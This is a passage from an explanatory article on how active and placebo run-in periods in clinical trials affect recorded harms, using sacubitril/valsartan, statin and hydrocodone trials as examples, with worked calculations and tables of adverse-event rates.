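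However, according to a summary of Desai and colleagues' paper in ReachMD's *Literature*, adverse events or abnormal test results caused about two-thirds of run-in exits. That would be roughly 7% of the people who started the new drug, and would raise the estimate to 16.5%. The estimate also leaves out the 5.6% who had already dropped out because of enalapril. If all of them had also failed on sacubitril/valsartan, about 19.5% of everyone who entered the run-ins would have stopped it because of an adverse event. This assumption is extreme, because some of them had problems that sacubitril/valsartan causes less often, such as the cough caused by ACE inhibitors. But most of the people who left with weak kidneys, high potassium or low blood pressure could have expected the same trouble from the new drug.

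### How filtering on both drugs affects the comparison

A run-in on sacubitril/valsartan alone would have favoured that drug in the randomised comparison. Everyone randomised would already have tolerated it, while the control group could still have included people who could not tolerate enalapril. The investigators added an enalapril run-in, which removed those people too, so the trial fairly compares the drugs among people who can tolerate both. In that population, slightly fewer people stopped sacubitril/valsartan than enalapril because of adverse events (10.7% against 12.2%).

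But most people considered for the new drug were already taking an ACE inhibitor or an ARB without much difficulty, and had to decide whether to switch. For them, only the new drug carried a risk of early intolerance. The 9,419 people who finished the enalapril run-in were in a similar position. If they had all switched, about 15.5% would eventually have stopped because of an adverse event. If they had all stayed on enalapril, about 12.2% would have stopped, assuming the 977 people who failed the second run-in did no worse on enalapril than everyone else.

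The 977 patients would probably have done worse than average on enalapril, because low blood pressure and weak kidneys cause problems with both drugs. But the two totals would be equal only if about 44% of them had stopped enalapril because of an adverse event. That seems high for people who had just completed two weeks on it at the full dose. The trial found that fewer people stopped the new drug, but the reverse could well be true for patients deciding whether to switch. This calculation uses summary figures, with unknowns on both sides, and does not affect the finding that the new drug saved lives.

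During the sacubitril/valsartan run-in, 228 people (2.4%) had an episode of low blood pressure, but only about half of them had to leave, so many people prone to the problem were still randomised. After randomisation, low blood pressure was still more common on sacubitril/valsartan (14.0%) than on enalapril (9.2%), a relative risk of about 1.5. (The label reports 18% and 12%, presumably because it counts episodes differently.) Equal numbers in the two groups stopped treatment because of low blood pressure. This could be because the run-in had already removed the people who could not tolerate it, but it could also be because most of the episodes were mild.

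Before randomisation, the trial removed patients who could not tolerate one or other of the two drugs, which lowered the recorded rate of severe reactions to both. Because this kind of filter tends to exclude the worst reactions and leave the common, bearable ones, the randomised data are a better guide to how often people on sacubitril/valsartan feel dizzy than to how often they have to stop taking it.

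### Angioedema

Angioedema was the harm that most worried the drug's developers, because a similar earlier drug, omapatrilat, had failed over it. *Neprilysin Inhibitors and Bradykinin* (Campbell, 2018) explains the mechanism. Bradykinin is a small protein fragment that widens blood vessels and makes them leak. ACE and neprilysin both break it down, and omapatrilat blocks both enzymes, so bradykinin builds up. In people with high blood pressure, 2.17% of those who took omapatrilat developed angioedema, compared with 0.68% on enalapril. Sacubitril/valsartan blocks neprilysin but not ACE, because valsartan acts on the angiotensin receptor instead.

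In each PARADIGM-HF run-in, 0.1% of people (roughly ten) had angioedema. After randomisation the rate was 0.5% on sacubitril/valsartan and 0.2% on enalapril. The run-ins therefore removed few cases. Earlier ACE inhibitor treatment had filtered out more people, because almost anyone who had angioedema on one would have stopped taking it before the trial recruited. Patients taking an ARB might never have taken an ACE inhibitor, but the enalapril run-in exposed them to one for two weeks.

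The trial's average also depends on who took part. Among Black participants, 2.4% of those on sacubitril/valsartan had angioedema, against 0.5% on enalapril. These percentages are very uncertain because only 5% of participants were Black, around 210 in each group, which means about five cases on sacubitril/valsartan and one on enalapril. However, the drug's label does warn of a higher rate in Black patients.

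If the 2.4% is right, the rate among everyone else was about 0.4%, and the overall rate was 0.5% because only one in twenty participants was Black. At a clinic where 30% of the patients are Black, the same two rates would give an average of about 1%, twice the rate in the trial. This difference comes from the mix of patients, not from the run-in. Eligibility criteria that exclude people with weak kidneys affect the average in the same way.

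Later evidence on angioedema is more reassuring. *Ten years real-world experience with sacubitril/valsartan in patients with heart failure* (Savarese, Basile and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of a large US database with more than 40,000 new users of the drug. These new users had a much lower risk of angioedema than people who had previously taken an ACE inhibitor or an ARB (hazard ratio 0.18, or about a fifth of the rate). Doctors would have steered patients with a history of angioedema away from the drug, as the label requires, which explains some of the difference. The difference may also arise because people who switch from an ACE inhibitor without the recommended 36-hour gap briefly have both enzymes blocked, a risk new users do not face.

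### Who dropped out, and what reweighting can recover

Desai and colleagues examined whether the losses before randomisation had distorted the trial's main result. Of the people who entered the run-ins, 19.8% left before randomisation, and they tended to be sicker. People whose kidneys filtered less than 60 ml a minute had about 1.5 times the odds of dropping out. People with lower blood pressure or higher levels of NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart, were also more likely to drop out. People in Central and Eastern Europe were less likely to drop out than people elsewhere, which shows that dropping out depends on doctors and patients as well as on the drug.

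The main result was a hazard ratio of 0.80 (95% interval 0.73 to 0.87) for cardiovascular death or hospital admission for heart failure. Fewer people on sacubitril/valsartan also died from any cause (17.0%, compared with 19.8% on enalapril). Desai and colleagues used inverse probability weighting to check whether the benefit would have held in everyone who entered the run-ins.

The analysts first estimate p, each person's probability of completing the run-in, from characteristics recorded at the start, such as age, blood pressure and kidney function. They then count each randomised person 1/p times. Suppose 100 people with weak kidneys and 100 with healthy kidneys enter a run-in, and 70 of the first group and 90 of the second complete it. Each remaining person with weak kidneys counts as 1/0.7, or 1.43 people, and each with healthy kidneys as 1/0.9, or 1.11. The weighted sample again contains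 100 of each. If 30% of the people with weak kidneys and 10% of those with healthy kidneys have an event, the unweighted rate among the 160 who remain is 18.75%. The weighted rate is 20%, which is the rate all 200 would have had.

Reweighting works if the people who stayed can stand in for the people who left, once recorded characteristics are taken into account. That assumption is fairly reasonable for estimating the drug's benefit. Someone with weak kidneys who finished the run-in probably has about as much to gain from the drug as someone with equally weak kidneys who would have finished it on a slower schedule. Reweighting left the hazard ratio at 0.80. Desai and colleagues also tried the less generous assumption that the people who left would have benefited equally from the new drug and enalapril. The hazard ratio rose to 0.84 (0.78 to 0.91), so the benefit shrank by about a fifth but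 remained clear.

PARAGON-HF, a trial of the same drug in people with an ejection fraction of 45% or higher, also lost 924 of 5,746 people (16.1%) during its run-ins. Reweighting the results gave sicker people more weight, so the estimated rates of death and hospital admission rose, but the drug's relative effect hardly changed, with the rate ratio moving from 0.87 to 0.86.

Reweighting cannot recover the harm in the same way, because the people who left for an adverse event left because of the outcome being estimated. In the invented example from the first section, 100 of 1,000 people were susceptible to a drug, the run-in removed 80 of them, and the recorded event rate fell from 6.8% to 3.0%. If the susceptible people look like everyone else when they enter, each of the 920 who remain has the same estimated chance of completing the run-in, 92%, and so the same weight, 1.09. Weighting then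 increases both the number of people and the number of events by 9%, and the rate stays at 3.0%.

If a blood test could identify susceptible people perfectly, the analysts would know that only 20 in 100 of them completed the run-in. They could then recover the 6.8% figure by giving each of those 20 a weight of five. Even this assumes that the 20 who remain react as badly as the 80 who left, but in practice the run-in would remove the worst affected first.

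PARADIGM-HF was probably much closer to the first case. Its predictors of dropping out were weak, and many people who had them completed both run-ins without trouble. According to ReachMD's summary, this shows how hard it is to predict who will not tolerate the drug. The unchanged hazard ratio is therefore good evidence that the benefit applies beyond the people who were randomised, but it gives very little information about how often the drug would have harmed those who were not.

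### Trials with a shorter run-in or none

The label's warning implies that trials with weaker filters should record more intolerance, and LIFE, which tested the drug in people with advanced heart failure, fits that prediction. The American College of Cardiology's *Tolerability of Sacubitril/Valsartan in Advanced Heart Failure* (2022) reports that all 445 candidates in the trial's run-in took the lowest dose, a quarter of the PARADIGM-HF target, for three to seven days. To pass, according to ReachMD, they needed a systolic blood pressure of at least 90 mm Hg, no symptoms of low blood pressure and a creatinine level no higher than 2.0 mg/dL. Unlike PARADIGM-HF, LIFE did not require them to have tolerated an ACE inhibitor or an ARB first.

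Seventy-three people failed the week-long run-in before randomisation. Published accounts give this as 18%, which implies a denominator of about 405, whereas 73 out of 445 would be 16%. Of those randomised to sacubitril/valsartan, 29% stopped it during the 24-week trial, compared with 21% of those randomised to valsartan alone, a difference that could be due to chance. Across both stages, about 40% of the people who started sacubitril/valsartan stopped it within six months.

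That is far more than in PARADIGM-HF, but much of the gap arises because the LIFE patients were much sicker. They had symptoms at rest or on the slightest effort, while 70% of the PARADIGM-HF patients had only mild symptoms. The 29% also includes people who stopped for reasons other than an adverse event.

In LIFE, people who were not taking an ACE inhibitor or an ARB at screening were more likely to fail the run-in, and the same was true in PARAGON-HF. The four-week rule in PARADIGM-HF excluded such people. The label now recommends that they start on half the usual dose.

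In PIONEER-HF, by contrast, investigators randomised people in hospital with worsening heart failure to sacubitril/valsartan or enalapril without a run-in. Savarese and colleagues report that rates of worsening kidney function, high potassium, symptomatic low blood pressure and angioedema were comparable in the two groups. This supports the view that patients tolerate the drug about as well as enalapril even without a run-in to remove those who cannot tolerate it. It does not show that the absolute rates in PARADIGM-HF were right, because both PIONEER-HF groups could have had similar rates that were higher than those recorded in the run-in trials.

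### Routine care

Savarese and colleagues reviewed 45 papers on the drug's use outside trials and concluded that its benefits and safety in routine care mirrored those in trials. One of the nine authors works for Novartis. Some of the figures look similar. In PROVE-HF, a study in which all 794 participants took the drug, 17.6% had low blood pressure and 13.2% had high potassium within 12 months. The label gives 18% and 12% for PARADIGM-HF, but those patients were followed for a median of about two years.

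The doses, however, were very different. In German pharmacy records, two-thirds of patients started on the lowest dose, doctors tried to raise it in only 41% of them within six months, and 21% eventually reached the target. Across the studies in the review, only 15% to 25% of patients reached the dose everyone in PARADIGM-HF had to tolerate before randomisation. If patients on lower doses have about as many adverse events as the trial's participants, those patients are probably more prone to harm, or their doctors are keeping the dose down because of harm.

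The review also reports that 29% of patients in the German data were no longer taking the drug after a year. The figure was 27% in combined records from the United States, Britain and Sweden, which covered 29,546 people who started it after a hospital stay for heart failure. These records do not include the reasons for stopping, which could include the price, so the figures can't be compared directly with the 10.7% or the estimate of 15.5%. Even so, doctors who took the 10.7% over two years as the chance that a patient would have to give up the drug would have been surprised by how many stopped.

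Between 22% and 34% of people who start sacubitril/valsartan in routine care have not been taking an ACE inhibitor or an ARB. PARADIGM-HF provides the least evidence about these patients, and guidelines differ on how strongly to recommend the drug for them. European guidelines strongly recommend it as a replacement for an ACE inhibitor in people who still have symptoms, and Savarese and colleagues attribute this wording to the trial's run-in design. The European recommendation is weaker for people new to this kind of treatment. American guidelines give the drug their strongest recommendation whether or not the patient has taken an ACE inhibitor before.

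### Whether run-ins lower recorded harm in general

PARADIGM-HF is a single trial, and a favourable one for the argument, because the drug's label states that the run-in lowered the recorded rates of adverse reactions. The FDA also judged that run-ins had made carvedilol look better tolerated than it was. Critics have long worried that such cases are typical. Rees and colleagues describe Pablos-Méndez's comparison of two trials of aspirin in doctors. American doctors who had passed a run-in took their tablets 90% of the time and had 44% fewer heart attacks on aspirin. British doctors, who had no run-in, took theirs 70% of the time and had 3% fewer. The trials differed in other ways, and the comparison concerns benefit and adherence, so it offers only a hint about harm.

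Murphy and colleagues ran a broader test by reviewing 66 cardiovascular trials with a run-in and 111 without. They matched each run-in trial with similar trials of the same drug class that had no run-in, then divided the relative risk of stopping treatment because of adverse events in the run-in trials by the relative risk in the matched trials. A ratio below 1 would mean the run-in trials recorded less relative harm. The ratio was 1.05, with a 95% interval of 0.85 to 1.21 in the text and 0.85 to 1.29 in the results table. They concluded that run-ins were unlikely to bias estimates of relative harm.

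That conclusion is stronger than the data support. When Murphy and colleagues used a regression on all the trials instead of matching them, and adjusted for differences such as age and length of follow-up, the ratio was 0.86 (0.68 to 1.07). The interval still includes no effect, but the estimate suggests that run-in trials recorded 14% less relative harm. The direction of the estimate changed with the method, so these data cannot settle much.

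A bigger problem is that the trials used different kinds of run-in. Forty-two of the 66 had only a placebo run-in, fourteen had only an active run-in and nine had both. If placebo run-ins had no effect on the relative risk and active ones cut it by 30%, 23 trials would be affected and the average ratio across all 66 would be about 0.88, which is inside the interval for the matched comparison. Murphy and colleagues' results are therefore compatible with a cut of nearly a third in the trials that could have filtered out intolerant people. The results do make it unlikely that run-ins of every kind produce a large fall in relative harm.

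A ratio of relative risks can also miss the fall in harm from removing people at high background risk, because removing them may leave the relative risk unchanged. Murphy and colleagues compared absolute rates in the control groups, where people stopped treatment because of adverse events at a rate of 12.8 per 1,000 person-years in the run-in trials and 34.9 in the others. The difference is in the expected direction and looks large, but the rates varied so much between trials that it could be due to chance.

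The effect of a run-in on recorded harm may also depend on the kind of drug. Murphy and colleagues looked only at established treatments for blood pressure, cholesterol and blood sugar, most of which people tolerate well. In their trials, active run-ins excluded a median of 13.5% of patients and placebo run-ins 12.3%. If hardly more people leave on the real drug than on a placebo, most of those who leave are probably missing doses or losing interest, and removing them will have little effect on recorded harm. In PARADIGM-HF, by contrast, more than half of the people who left the second run-in left because of an adverse event.

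The same caution applies to a review of 106 trials of DPP-4 inhibitors, a family of tablets for type 2 diabetes, which also found no clear difference between trials with and without a run-in. The reviewers chose these drugs because companies had tested them both ways, which was true of fewer than 5% of the 258 medicines they considered. But DPP-4 inhibitors cause few side effects that make people stop, and run-ins in diabetes trials typically use placebo or the patient's existing treatment, so the result is reassuring only about those trials. For sacubitril/valsartan, which one in seventeen people cannot take for a month, the run-in records are much better evidence.

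## Statins: placebo run-ins, active run-ins and the dispute over muscle pain

Millions of people take statins to lower their cholesterol and so prevent heart attacks and strokes, and many of them blame the tablets for aching muscles. Some of the large statin trials had an active run-in, in which every candidate took the drug for a few weeks before randomisation, as in PARADIGM-HF with sacubitril/valsartan. Critics say this removed the people whose muscles hurt. Researchers have been able to test this criticism unusually well, because they have compared trials with and without active run-ins and have also recruited people who had given up statins.

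### The Heart Protection Study

The Heart Protection Study compared 40 mg of simvastatin a day with placebo for about five years in British adults at high risk of a heart attack or stroke. Researchers at Oxford University ran it, and its funders included Britain's Medical Research Council, a public body, and the British Heart Foundation, a charity. *Effects of simvastatin 40 mg daily on muscle and liver adverse effects* (Armitage, Bowman and colleagues, 2009) states that the investigators worked independently of all funders. One of the five members of the writing committee was a retired employee of Merck, the maker of simvastatin, and held stock options in the company.

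The investigators screened 63,603 people, and 32,145 entered the run-in, taking placebo for four weeks and then simvastatin for four to six weeks. The run-in gave the laboratory time to check blood samples and family doctors time to object. The investigators also used it to find people who would keep taking tablets for years, and they planned to drop anyone who had an adverse effect or believed they had one.

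11,609 people (36%) dropped out and 20,536 went on to randomisation. The table lists why the 8,171 who left before their randomisation appointment did so.

| Reason for leaving | Reported in placebo weeks | Reported in simvastatin weeks | Phase unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal screening blood test | 1,132 | – | – |
| Doctor advised against taking part | 797 | 577 | 1 |
| Own wishes | 854 | 848 | 0 |
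| Heart attack, angina, stroke, cancer or death | 25 | 53 | 2 |
| Other adverse event | 193 | 219 | 0 |
| Other or unknown reason | 28 | 19 | 294 |
| Missed the appointment, no reason given | 0 | 0 | 3,129 |

If simvastatin had been making many people ill within weeks, far more should have left because of adverse events in the simvastatin phase than in the placebo phase. The numbers were close, at 219 in the simvastatin phase and 193 in the placebo phase, even though the simvastatin phase was sometimes longer. The clinics also recorded when a person reported leaving, not when the symptom began, so some people whose symptoms began in the placebo phase may have been counted in the simvastatin phase.

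A further 3,438 people came to the appointment but were not randomised, mostly because they did not want to continue or seemed unlikely to keep taking the tablets. Staff asked everyone about muscle symptoms. The charge centres on the 531 people (2.2% of those who came) who were excluded because they reported new, unexplained symptoms.

Armitage and colleagues argue that excluding these 531 people made little difference, because about 6% of participants reported muscle symptoms at each later visit, whether they were taking simvastatin or placebo. The later visits were four to six months apart and the run-in lasted only eight to ten weeks, so the monthly rates are closer together than 2.2% and 6%. But the rate on simvastatin in the run-in was no higher than the later rate on placebo.

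Even if simvastatin had caused all 531 cases, it would have affected about one in 45 of the people who came to the appointment. A much larger harm could have gone unseen only among the people who gave other reasons or none, and the 3,129 who missed their appointment are a gap in the records. However, almost the same number of people chose to withdraw in the placebo and simvastatin phases, which suggests that simvastatin was not the main reason they did so.

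After randomisation, 33% of people in each group reported muscle pain or weakness at least once in five years. Muscle pain led 60 people to stop simvastatin and 62 to stop placebo. Simvastatin did appear to cause a few cases of myopathy. There were ten cases on simvastatin and four on placebo, a risk difference of 0.06 percentage points over five years. The investigators defined myopathy as unexplained muscle pain or weakness with a blood level of creatine kinase, an enzyme that leaks from damaged muscle, more than ten times the upper limit of normal.

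### How a placebo run-in changes recorded harm

Removing people who miss tablets or stop replying, as a placebo run-in does, can change the recorded harm in two ways.

If people who fail a run-in are sicker than average, removing them lowers the background rate of adverse events. The evidence that they are sicker is mixed. In the calcium and vitamin D trial that Rees and colleagues studied, women who failed the run-in had poorer physical health scores than women who passed. Men who failed were younger than men who passed, and more of them were single or had not finished school, but their physical health was about the same.

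The people who remain also take more of the drug, so any harm it causes is easier to see. Suppose 40% of candidates never take their tablets and have a 4% background risk of some event, compared with 2% for everyone else. Also suppose the drug adds 5 percentage points to the risk of those who take it.

| | Everyone randomised | Only people who take their tablets |
|---|---|---|
| Event rate on the drug | 5.8% | 7.0% |
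| Event rate on placebo | 2.8% | 2.0% |
| Risk difference | 3.0 points | 5.0 points |
| Relative risk | 2.1 | 3.5 |

In this example the placebo run-in lowers the background rate and raises the recorded harm of the drug. The 5-point figure is the better guide for a patient who plans to take the drug every day, while the 3-point figure describes the effect of prescribing it to everyone when some of them don't take it.

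ASCEND, the postal trial that lost more than 40% of its candidates this way, sent people with diabetes two months' supply of dummy aspirin and dummy omega-3 capsules. *Streamlined mail-based methods for large randomised trials* reports that most of those who left either did not want to continue or did not return their questionnaires. The run-in could not identify people who would bleed on aspirin, but the entry rules kept some of them out by excluding anyone with a recent stomach bleed or ulcer.

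ASCEND's absolute rates may still be unrepresentative. The investigators invited about 400,000 people and randomised 15,480, or 4%. Older people and those in deprived areas were less likely to volunteer. The investigators accept that such differences affect absolute harms and benefits, but expect the proportional effects to apply more widely.

The 22,071 American doctors in the Physicians' Health Study took their aspirin more reliably than the British doctors whose trial had no run-in (90% against 70%). If each tablet caused the same amount of extra bleeding in both groups, the American trial would have recorded about 1.3 times as much extra bleeding as the British one.

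An active run-in can also make evidence of harm more convincing. Lais (2026), in *Run-in Periods*, gives the example of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which randomised only people whose irregular heartbeats the drugs had already suppressed. More of them died on the drugs than on placebo, so the drugs harmed even patients for whom they seemed to be working.

People may still stop taking their tablets after a run-in. Over the five years of the Heart Protection Study, a third of the simvastatin group stopped their study tablets at some point, and 14% of the placebo group stopped theirs because they had started a statin outside the trial. Both changes make the groups more alike and hide some of the drug's harm. One of the four placebo patients with myopathy was taking cerivastatin, a statin that its manufacturer withdrew in 2001 because it damaged muscle too often.

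### Comparing trials with and without an active run-in

Up to a third of statin users report muscle symptoms in registries and ordinary practice, according to *Statin intolerance and statin-associated muscular pain*, a German review. *Managing Hypercholesterolemia in Adults Older Than 75 years*, an American expert consensus, says that these symptoms are more common in clinical practice than in trials "at least in part" because run-ins exclude patients with adverse effects.

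That explanation does not fit the Heart Protection Study, which recorded muscle symptoms in a third of its participants. This rate was as high as in clinical practice, but it was equally high on placebo. Registries have no placebo group, so they cannot separate pain caused by a statin from the aches that people in their sixties would have anyway.

The largest test is *Effect of statin therapy on muscle symptoms* (Reith, Baigent and colleagues, 2022), in which the Cholesterol Treatment Trialists' Collaboration pooled the original records of 19 double-blind trials of a statin against placebo, with 123,940 participants. Over a median of 4.3 years, 27.1% of people on a statin and 26.6% on placebo reported muscle pain or weakness, a relative risk of 1.03 (95% interval 1.01 to 1.06).

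Almost all of the excess came in the first year, when the relative risk was 1.07 (1.04 to 1.10), or 11 extra reports per 1,000 people treated for a year (6 to 16). The statin caused about one in 15 of the first-year reports from people taking one. After the first year there was no excess (relative risk 0.99). Stronger regimens had a first-year relative risk of 1.11, and some of their excess may have continued after that year.

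This timing makes it plausible that active run-ins lower the recorded rate of muscle pain. The excess was already present in the first three months, and an active run-in of four to six weeks covers part of that period. The people who felt worst would have left before counting began.

Reith and colleagues therefore divided the trials into those with an active run-in, a placebo run-in or no run-in. They found no apparent difference in first-year relative risk among these groups, and concluded that there was no evidence that run-ins had led to an underestimate.

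This is good evidence against a large run-in effect but only weak evidence against a small one. The researchers added the comparison after planning the main analysis, and the overall increase in muscle pain was only 7%. Even if half of the statistical information came from trials with an active run-in, the comparison could easily fail to distinguish a relative risk of 1.05 in those trials from 1.09 in the others. If those were the true risks, the excess without an active run-in would be about 14 per 1,000 in the first year instead of 11. The difference would matter for an accurate estimate, but 14 per 1,000 is still far below the third of patients who report symptoms in practice.

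Previous treatment is a smaller concern for the statin trials than for sacubitril/valsartan, where most candidates had already tolerated a related drug. All the statin trials excluded people known to have had a serious reaction to a statin, and many tried to exclude those with a known sensitivity. But most of these trials had finished recruiting before statins were in common use, so few candidates would have had a chance to learn how they reacted to one.

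### Trials in people who had given up statins

Two British trials avoided the problem of missing patients by recruiting people who had already blamed a statin for their symptoms. Both were n-of-1 trials, in which each person takes the drug and the placebo several times in random order and so acts as their own control.

*Side Effect Patterns in a Crossover Trial* (Howard, Wood and colleagues, 2021) reports on SAMSON, a trial that enrolled 60 people who had stopped taking statins because of intolerable symptoms that began within two weeks of starting. Such people would probably have left the Heart Protection Study during its simvastatin run-in. Each SAMSON participant received twelve one-month bottles, four containing atorvastatin at 20 mg a day, four containing placebo and four empty. Participants scored their symptoms every day on a phone app, from 0 for none to 100 for the worst imaginable,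 and could stop a month's tablets early if they felt too ill.

The average score was 8.0 in months without tablets, 15.4 on placebo and 16.3 on the statin. The statin and placebo scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.39). Howard and colleagues also calculated how much of the rise on the statin appeared on placebo as well:

(15.4 − 8.0) / (16.3 − 8.0) ≈ 0.9

The investigators concluded that about 90% of the symptoms were a nocebo effect, meaning harm that people feel because they expect it. That figure depends on the months with empty bottles, when participants knew they were taking nothing and could relax. The comparison between statin and placebo does not have this weakness, because the tablets looked the same. Six months after the trial, half of the participants were taking statins again.

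StatinWISE was a larger trial that focused on muscle symptoms. Herrett, Williamson and colleagues (2021), in *Statin treatment and muscle symptoms*, recruited 200 general-practice patients who had stopped a statin in the previous three years because of muscle symptoms or were thinking of doing so. Each was due to take 20 mg atorvastatin for three two-month periods and placebo for three. They rated their muscle symptoms from 0 to 10 every day in the last week of each period.

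The average score was 1.68 on the statin and 1.85 on placebo. After adjustment, the difference was −0.11 (95% interval −0.36 to 0.14), so the statin is unlikely to have worsened the average score by even a quarter of a point. Participants reported muscle symptoms in 62.5% of statin periods and 61.6% of placebo periods. Of the 113 people who finished and discussed their results, 74 had restarted a statin or meant to.

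These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that run-ins removed a large group of people whom statins hurt, but they don't rule out harm to some people. In SAMSON, participants stopped early in 21.6% of statin months and 17.2% of placebo months. In StatinWISE, intolerable muscle symptoms led 18 people to withdraw on the statin and 13 on placebo. Either difference could be due to chance. Howard and colleagues cite a third trial, GAUSS-3, in people who could not tolerate statins. About 22% stopped the statin within 28 days, and 15% stopped placebo. In all three trials, stopping was more common on the statin than on placebo, as one would expect if a small minority really do react to statins.

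An average can also hide a minority who feel worse on the statin. Seventeen of the 113 people in StatinWISE scored at least one point worse on the statin. Some of them would have done so by chance, since each person had only three periods on each treatment. Nine of the 17 still planned to restart statins.

Both trials lost many participants. In SAMSON, 49 of 60 people finished, and five of those who dropped out left because of severe symptoms. In StatinWISE, 86 of 200 did not finish, and 49 gave too little information for the main analysis. The losses were spread fairly evenly between statin and placebo periods, so they probably did not cause the null result. However, people who expected severe symptoms may never have volunteered.

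SAMSON excluded people who had had dangerous reactions to statins, and StatinWISE excluded those with persistent muscle pain and a high creatine kinase level. Neither trial provides evidence about myopathy, and neither tested more than 20 mg of atorvastatin, although the maximum dose is 80 mg.

### What the run-ins and the records did miss

The charge that active run-ins lower recorded harm is best supported for myopathy, though the numbers are tiny. Across the placebo-controlled trials, Reith and colleagues found a relative risk of myopathy of 3.04 in the first year and 1.28 afterwards. In the Heart Protection Study, about 29,000 people started the simvastatin run-in, and two of them developed myopathy and were not randomised. That is roughly 0.7 cases per 1,000 person-years, compared with 0.2 for the ten cases after randomisation. Two cases can't support a precise rate, but the direction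 matches the pooled trials. The recorded rate of myopathy was therefore too low for someone starting the drug, though the risk in those first weeks was still less than one in 10,000.

Researchers can still count some of these cases. *Independent risk factors for simvastatin-related myopathy*, an analysis of three large trials, included 11,371 people who took simvastatin with another drug in one trial's run-in but were not randomised. Seven more people developed myopathy in the other pre-randomisation periods, but the analysis left those periods out because they lacked comparable data on risk factors.

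For ordinary muscle pain, the way trials asked about symptoms probably matters more than the run-ins. The share of participants who reported muscle pain or weakness in the first year ranged from 1.0% to 60.5% across trials, depending on how actively staff looked for it. Reith and colleagues found no sign that the relative risk changed with the reporting rate. But if the relative risk is 1.07 in every trial, statins would add about 1 report per 1,000 people in a trial that records symptoms in 1% of participants, and about 40 per 1,000 in a trial that records them in 60%.

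The figure of 11 per 1,000 is therefore an average across trials that asked about muscle symptoms well and trials that asked badly. Reith and colleagues expected the relative risk to move towards 1 in trials with high reporting rates, because more of the reports in those trials would be unrelated to the drug. It did not, and the only explanation they could offer was a possible lack of statistical power.

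STOMP, a trial designed to study muscle, found a larger effect. After six months, 9.4% of people on 80 mg of atorvastatin had muscle pain, compared with 4.6% on placebo. The trial found no evidence of muscle damage. The dose was four times the one in SAMSON and StatinWISE, so the results are compatible, but a patient starting the highest dose has more reason to expect a real effect than the overall average implies.

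The problem of asking patients about harms also extends beyond muscle pain. In *Assessment of adverse effects attributed to statin therapy in product labels*, Reith, Blackwell and colleagues (2026) tested 66 other harms listed on statin labels, including poor sleep, memory loss and depression. They found a significant excess for only four: two kinds of abnormal liver test, changes in the urine and swelling. They concluded that regulators should revise the labels.

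Incomplete recording leaves fewer events to compare and makes any absolute excess look smaller, though it does not by itself bias the comparison between randomised groups. Fifteen of the 19 placebo-controlled trials set out to collect all adverse events. The Heart Protection Study and two others collected serious events and a selected list of others. The Heart Protection Study recorded minor symptoms other than muscle pain only if they made someone stop the tablets. LIPID, with 9,014 participants and a median follow-up of nearly six years, mainly collected serious events, so a participant could have slept badly or ached throughout the trial without this being recorded.

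## Opioids for chronic pain: randomising only patients who did well on the drug

Statins cause muscle pain so rarely that run-ins can have hidden very little of it. Opioids, strong painkillers such as morphine, oxycodone and hydrocodone, cause side effects much more often. Moore and McQuay (2005), in *Prevalence of opioid adverse events in chronic non-malignant pain*, pooled 34 trials of opioid tablets, most lasting four weeks or less, and found that 22% of the people on an opioid stopped taking it because of an adverse event. Companies often test opioids for chronic pain with randomised withdrawal trials, which randomise only people who have already done well on the drug.

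### From the first tablet to randomisation

Purdue Pharma used this design to test Hysingla ER, a hydrocodone tablet taken once a day. It recruited American adults who had had low back pain for at least three months and still rated it 5 or more out of 10 despite regular medication. Their average pain score was above 7.

The first phase was open-label, meaning that patients and staff knew which drug the patients were taking. The 905 people who entered it stopped their other medicines for chronic pain and started hydrocodone. For up to 45 days, staff adjusted each person's dose, to a maximum of 120 mg a day, to find one that controlled the pain and that the person could tolerate.

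To be randomised, a patient had to stay on one dose for about a week. On each of the last three days, the patient's average pain had to be 4 or lower and at least 2 points below the starting score, with no more than 10 mg a day of extra oxycodone. A trial of long-acting oxycodone described in *Patient-reported health-related quality of life, work productivity, and activity impairment* similarly randomised only people who tolerated the drug and had pain scores of 4 or lower.

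Purdue's investigators randomised 588 people, 296 to stay on their dose and 292 to switch to placebo, and followed them for 12 weeks. They lowered the placebo group's dose in steps over the first two weeks, without revealing who was in that group, because stopping an opioid suddenly can make people ill.

Randomised withdrawal removes people who cannot tolerate the drug, as the active run-ins in PARADIGM-HF did, but it also removes people whom the drug does not help. Its placebo group consists of people coming off a drug that was working for them. The design can therefore show whether a patient who is doing well on hydrocodone should stay on it, but a patient deciding whether to start needs to know what happened to all 905 patients.

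### Adverse events in each phase

About 35% of the people who started hydrocodone were never randomised. Adverse events led 10% to stop, 7% did not qualify, 5% got too little relief, 5% chose to leave, and the rest left for other reasons. The table compares the open-label phase with the randomised one. The rates of individual symptoms come from Hysingla's US label, revised in December 2025.

| | Open-label hydrocodone (905) | Randomised to hydrocodone (296) | Randomised to placebo (292) |
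|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped because of an adverse event | 10% | 6% | 3% |
| Nausea | 16% | 8% | 5% |
| Constipation | 9% | 3% | 2% |
| Vomiting | 7% | 6% | 3% |
| Dizziness | 7% | 3% | 2% |
| Drowsiness | 5% | 1% | 1% |

Drowsiness and constipation are two of the best-known effects of opioids, and in Moore and McQuay's trials they affected about 14% and 15% of people on an opioid. Someone who compared only the two randomised groups in the hydrocodone trial would conclude that the drug does not cause drowsiness and barely causes constipation.

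The calculation used for sacubitril/valsartan also gives a harm rate for everyone who started hydrocodone. In the open-label phase, about 90 of the 905 people who started stopped because of an adverse event. If all 588 who reached randomisation had stayed on hydrocodone and stopped at the recorded rate of 6%, about 35 more would have stopped. The total is about 125 of 905, or 14%, more than twice the rate in the randomised phase. The investigators also counted the adverse events that led people to stop, which gives 11% for the open-label phase and 4% for the randomised phase, instead of 10% and 6%. The total is still about 14%.

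At least 16% of all patients who started the drug had nausea. The figure could have been as high as 21% if none of the patients who had nausea after randomisation had also had it before.

The open-label phase, like the PARADIGM-HF run-ins, had no control group. If 3% of people on placebo stop because of an adverse event in 12 weeks, then one or two of the ten percentage points would have occurred without the drug. Some people may also have felt ill because they had given up their previous medicines. But roughly half of the participants were already taking opioids at entry, so they had probably found they could tolerate them. The rate among people new to opioids may well have been higher than 14%.

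The same selection affects the benefit. After 12 weeks, 65% of the hydrocodone group had at least 30% less pain than when they entered the trial, compared with 53% of the placebo group. That is one extra person with that much relief for every eight who stayed on the drug. But only 65% of the people who started hydrocodone reached randomisation, so the figure is about one in 13 for everyone who starts it. By this estimate, more of the people who start hydrocodone will stop it because of an adverse event than will get this extra relief.

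### What happens to the placebo group

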